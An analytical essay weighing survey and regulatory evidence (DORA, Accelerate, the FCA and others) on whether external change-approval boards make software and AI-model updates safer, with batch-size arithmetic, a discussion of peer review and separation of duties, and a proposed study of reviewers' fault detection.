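*Accelerate*, by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, has the harshest wording. In a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, it concludes that approval by an external body "simply doesn't work" to make systems more stable and is worse than having no approval process at all.

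In a 2019 survey, respondents whose organisations required outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be "low performers", a group that made up 12 per cent of the sample. If half of all respondents had such a process, about 17 per cent of that half would be low performers, compared with 7 per cent of the other half. Most respondents with outside approval would therefore still be in a better-performing group.

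The sources agree on speed but differ on other findings. Puppet Labs reported no effect on recovery time, while *Accelerate* reports a harmful one. *Accelerate* also states in an early chapter that having a change advisory board did not predict performance, which is hard to reconcile with its later conclusion. DORA's 2019 report summarises the 2014 result as a negative correlation between heavy approval and failure rates. Taken literally, this would mean that heavy approval was associated with fewer failures, which Puppet Labs did not find.

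For significant updates, the surveys' most important disagreement is about requiring approval only for risky changes. *Accelerate* found no correlation between this practice and performance, according to *Book thoughts and notes accelerate*. DORA's 2019 survey also asked about significant changes, but it specified approval by an outside body or a senior manager, and it found that this was associated with worse performance. The results may differ because who approves a change matters more than whether anyone does.

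### How delay could make releases more dangerous

According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, people far from a change may not understand its implications, so they are poor at finding errors in it. Finished changes also pile up while the team waits for these people to approve them, so the team releases them together in a larger, riskier batch.

Forsgren, Rothenberger and colleagues (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Software Delivery Performance Profiles*, connect batch size to cost with a model that manufacturers have used since 1913. Each release has a fixed cost, such as preparing documents for a board, and each finished change costs something while it waits. In the standard form of the model, the cheapest batch is:

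batch size = √(2 × changes per week × cost of a release ÷ weekly cost of delaying one change)

Suppose a team finishes 10 changes a week, each release takes 2 hours of work, and delaying one change for a week is as bad as losing 0.4 hours of work. Batches of 10 changes minimize the combined loss from release work and delay, so the team should release weekly. If a board's paperwork raises the work per release to 32 hours, the best batch size is 40 changes, which means releasing every four weeks.

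If each change has a 2 per cent chance of containing a fault, a batch of 10 has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 40 has a 55 per cent chance. But the team still produces one fault every five weeks on average, so a higher failure rate per release doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Large batches add danger because they are harder to test and their problems are much harder to trace, as Octopus Deploy's *Continuous Delivery Office Hours E6* points out. When a batch of 40 fails, engineers have 40 possible causes to consider instead of 10, or 780 possible pairs instead of 45 if two changes caused the fault together.

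DORA reported in 2019 that its data supported this chain from approvals to larger batches to more failures. However, the size of a software change is hard to measure objectively, and in the 2020 paper Forsgren and colleagues infer it from how often a team releases. That works for a website that changes constantly, but a supplier that retrains a medical model once a year would appear to have very large batches even if each release contained one change.

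The argument applies to some AI updates. If OpenAI had released the adjustments in its April 2025 ChatGPT update one at a time, it could have found the harmful one more easily. But engineers cannot divide every update this way. Retraining on new data can change a model's behaviour on all inputs at once. Releasing the retrained model to one hospital first limits how many patients it affects, but does not make the change smaller.

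### What the failure figures can show

The claim that outside approval does not prevent failures has weaker support than the claim that it slows teams down. In 2014 Puppet Labs found that the failure rate did not correlate with any specific practice, including automated testing and version control (keeping a full record of every change), both of which the researchers recommend. If the missing correlation is evidence against approval boards, it is equally evidence against automated tests. More likely, the survey measured failures poorly. The researchers left the failure rate out of their performance measure that year, so a team could count as a high performer however often its changes failed.

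The 2019 survey had a different problem, which was that its bands for failure rates were too wide to show some large improvements. DORA used six bands, and the best ran from 0 to 15 per cent. The typical elite, high and medium performers were all in that band. If a board had cut a team's failures from 10 per cent of changes to 2 per cent, the team would still have given the same answer.

Time spent waiting for approval also worsens a team's performance score, even if the reviewers use it to find a dangerous error, because lead time starts when the code is finished. That is reasonable for an online shop, where delay is expensive and a bad release can often be reversed within the hour, but it is a poor way to judge a change to flight controls.

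The surveys also cannot establish that heavy approval causes instability. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so unstable teams would have more approvals even if the approvals helped. Each survey asked people only once, so the researchers could not compare a team before and after it introduced a board.

DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that the sample probably consists of teams already familiar with DevOps. Google Cloud and Puppet also sell products for the style of work the surveys favour. Martin Fowler, a software developer who wrote a foreword to *Accelerate*, recommends the book but cautions that surveys "capture subjective perceptions". He would trust the results more if other teams confirmed them by other methods. *A review of Accelerate* calls most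 of the book's advice fine but its claim to scientific validation questionable.

### Records from British financial firms

For *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, instead analysed records of more than a million changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. Change advisory boards had approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and some had rejected none all year. The FCA questioned whether such boards were an effective check.

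A high approval rate is ambiguous, because a team that expects questions from a board may fix problems beforehand. The failure rates are also ambiguous. Major changes generally got more scrutiny, but about 3.8 per cent of them caused an incident, compared with 1.6 per cent of all changes. Firms said major changes were more complex and hard to break into smaller parts, so they might have failed even more often without a board. Both rates would fall into DORA's best band, so its survey could not have distinguished them.

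Emergency changes give the sceptics some support. Firms shortened the usual review for these changes, yet only 1.5 per cent caused a new incident. The FCA suggests that staff may have been especially careful, or may have recorded any new problems under the incident they were already trying to fix.

Like DORA, the FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases did better. It also found fewer incidents at firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year, and at firms that used a wide range of technical and business knowledge to assess what a change might affect. These findings are also correlations, and most of the incidents were disrupted services rather than injuries. Still, the findings suggest that the choice of reviewers matters, and the firms themselves wanted a range of subject experts to examine major changes.

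Other industry research also distinguishes heavy approval from good review. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability or failure rates, while effective change management correlated strongly with better availability. Puppet's *2019 State of DevOps Report* found that one of the five practices most closely tied to better security was having security experts evaluate automated tests and review changes to high-risk code. Of these surveys, Puppet's comes closest to testing review by specialists, though they reviewed only the changes to high-risk code.

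### Peer review and the separation of duties

DORA recommends instead that a colleague on the same team review each change soon after the work is done. Automated tests then run on every change, and monitoring catches problems they miss. DORA also recommends flagging high-risk changes early so they get extra scrutiny. The board coordinates teams, helps them improve their procedures, and advises on major decisions, such as whether to accept more risk to launch sooner, but it no longer approves individual changes.

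Many regulated companies must follow separation of duties, a rule that the person who makes a change cannot also approve it. DORA cites the payment card industry's security standard as one source of such rules. Companies often use a board to comply, but the rule is only meant to prevent one person from controlling the whole process, and software can do that too. For example, if an engineer lowers the alarm threshold of a hospital model, the system blocks the release until the tests have passed and a second engineer, logged in under their own name, has approved the change. It also stores both names with the exact change, which gives an auditor a better record than meeting minutes.

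The second engineer satisfies the rule but is not an independent reviewer, because both engineers may answer to the same manager, face the same deadline, and share the same blind spots. Boeing's engineers discussed a faulty sensor among themselves in 2016 and wrongly concluded that pilots would cope.

Peer review also doesn't give a team knowledge it lacks. Another programmer can confirm that the new threshold is in the right place in the code, but not how many extra alarms a ward can handle. DORA objects to reviewers who are far from the work, so a nurse on the team who approves changes in the same system would fit its model well. So would an automated test whose pass mark was set by a clinician, as it would be by the process expert in a European drug factory. Either would take less time than a monthly meeting, which matters most to a small hospital with few clinicians to spare.

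### AI-written code

DORA's recent reports cover AI tools that help people write software, rather than updates to AI models. They are still relevant because these tools increase the amount of code that people have to review.

In DORA's 2024 data, a 25 per cent increase in AI use was associated with an estimated 1.5 per cent fall in delivery speed and a 7.2 per cent fall in stability, according to *AI Impact Brief*. Laura Tacho, quoted on the same page, explains that "batch size seems to increase" when people use AI. Almost all respondents to the June and July 2025 survey behind DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) were using AI. In *DORA 2025*, Harvey (2025) reports that AI use was now associated with faster delivery, but often still with lower stability. Harvey told TechTarget that this was no surprise, since there is always pressure to move faster and stability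 comes second.

*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) describes a 2026 DORA report on the financial return from AI. In DORA's model, the share of changes that fail rises from 5 to 6 per cent after a company adopts AI. The article also cites rises of 242 per cent in incidents per pull request (a proposed change to the code) and nearly 60 per cent in monthly incidents. If the last two figures came from the same teams, pull requests must have fallen by more than half, although the article reports that teams were completing more tasks. Either each request became much larger, or the figures describe different groups.

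The direction of the effect is consistent across three years of reports, though its size is uncertain. The effect complicates DORA's own remedy, peer review, which works only if colleagues have time to read what they approve. A team whose AI tools produce twice as much code needs twice as much reviewing, or better automated tests, to keep the same level of scrutiny.

### A direct comparison of updates with and without review

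These surveys provide little evidence about rare, severe harm. Only 5 per cent of DORA's 2019 respondents, or about 50 people, worked in healthcare and pharmaceuticals, and some of them may have run websites or billing systems. The definition of a failed change is also better suited to a service that crashes than to a model that becomes less accurate. An updated sepsis model that misses more patients still produces scores, so people may not realise that it needs repair.

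Neither the surveys nor the FCA's records compare similar updates with and without expert review, and neither counts deaths or injuries. The National Academies committee that recommended review boards for machine learning cited no such comparison either. The case for expert review of AI updates therefore rests mainly on investigations of particular failures. These show what a reviewer could have caught, but not how often reviewers catch such problems or how many good updates they delay.

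A randomised trial would be difficult because serious harm is rare. If 1 per cent of updates caused serious harm without expert review, and review halved that figure, researchers would need about 4,700 updates in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical confidence. The FDA authorised only 794 AI devices from 2023 to 2025, and few of them had a plan for later updates.

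Researchers could learn more quickly by planting known faults in some test versions of a model and giving the same versions to a general approval board, the developers' colleagues and a group that included clinicians. They could then record how many faults each group found, how many sound updates it rejected and how long it took. This would test the claim that distant reviewers miss what people closer to the work can see, although it would measure how well reviewers detect faults rather than how many injuries they prevent.
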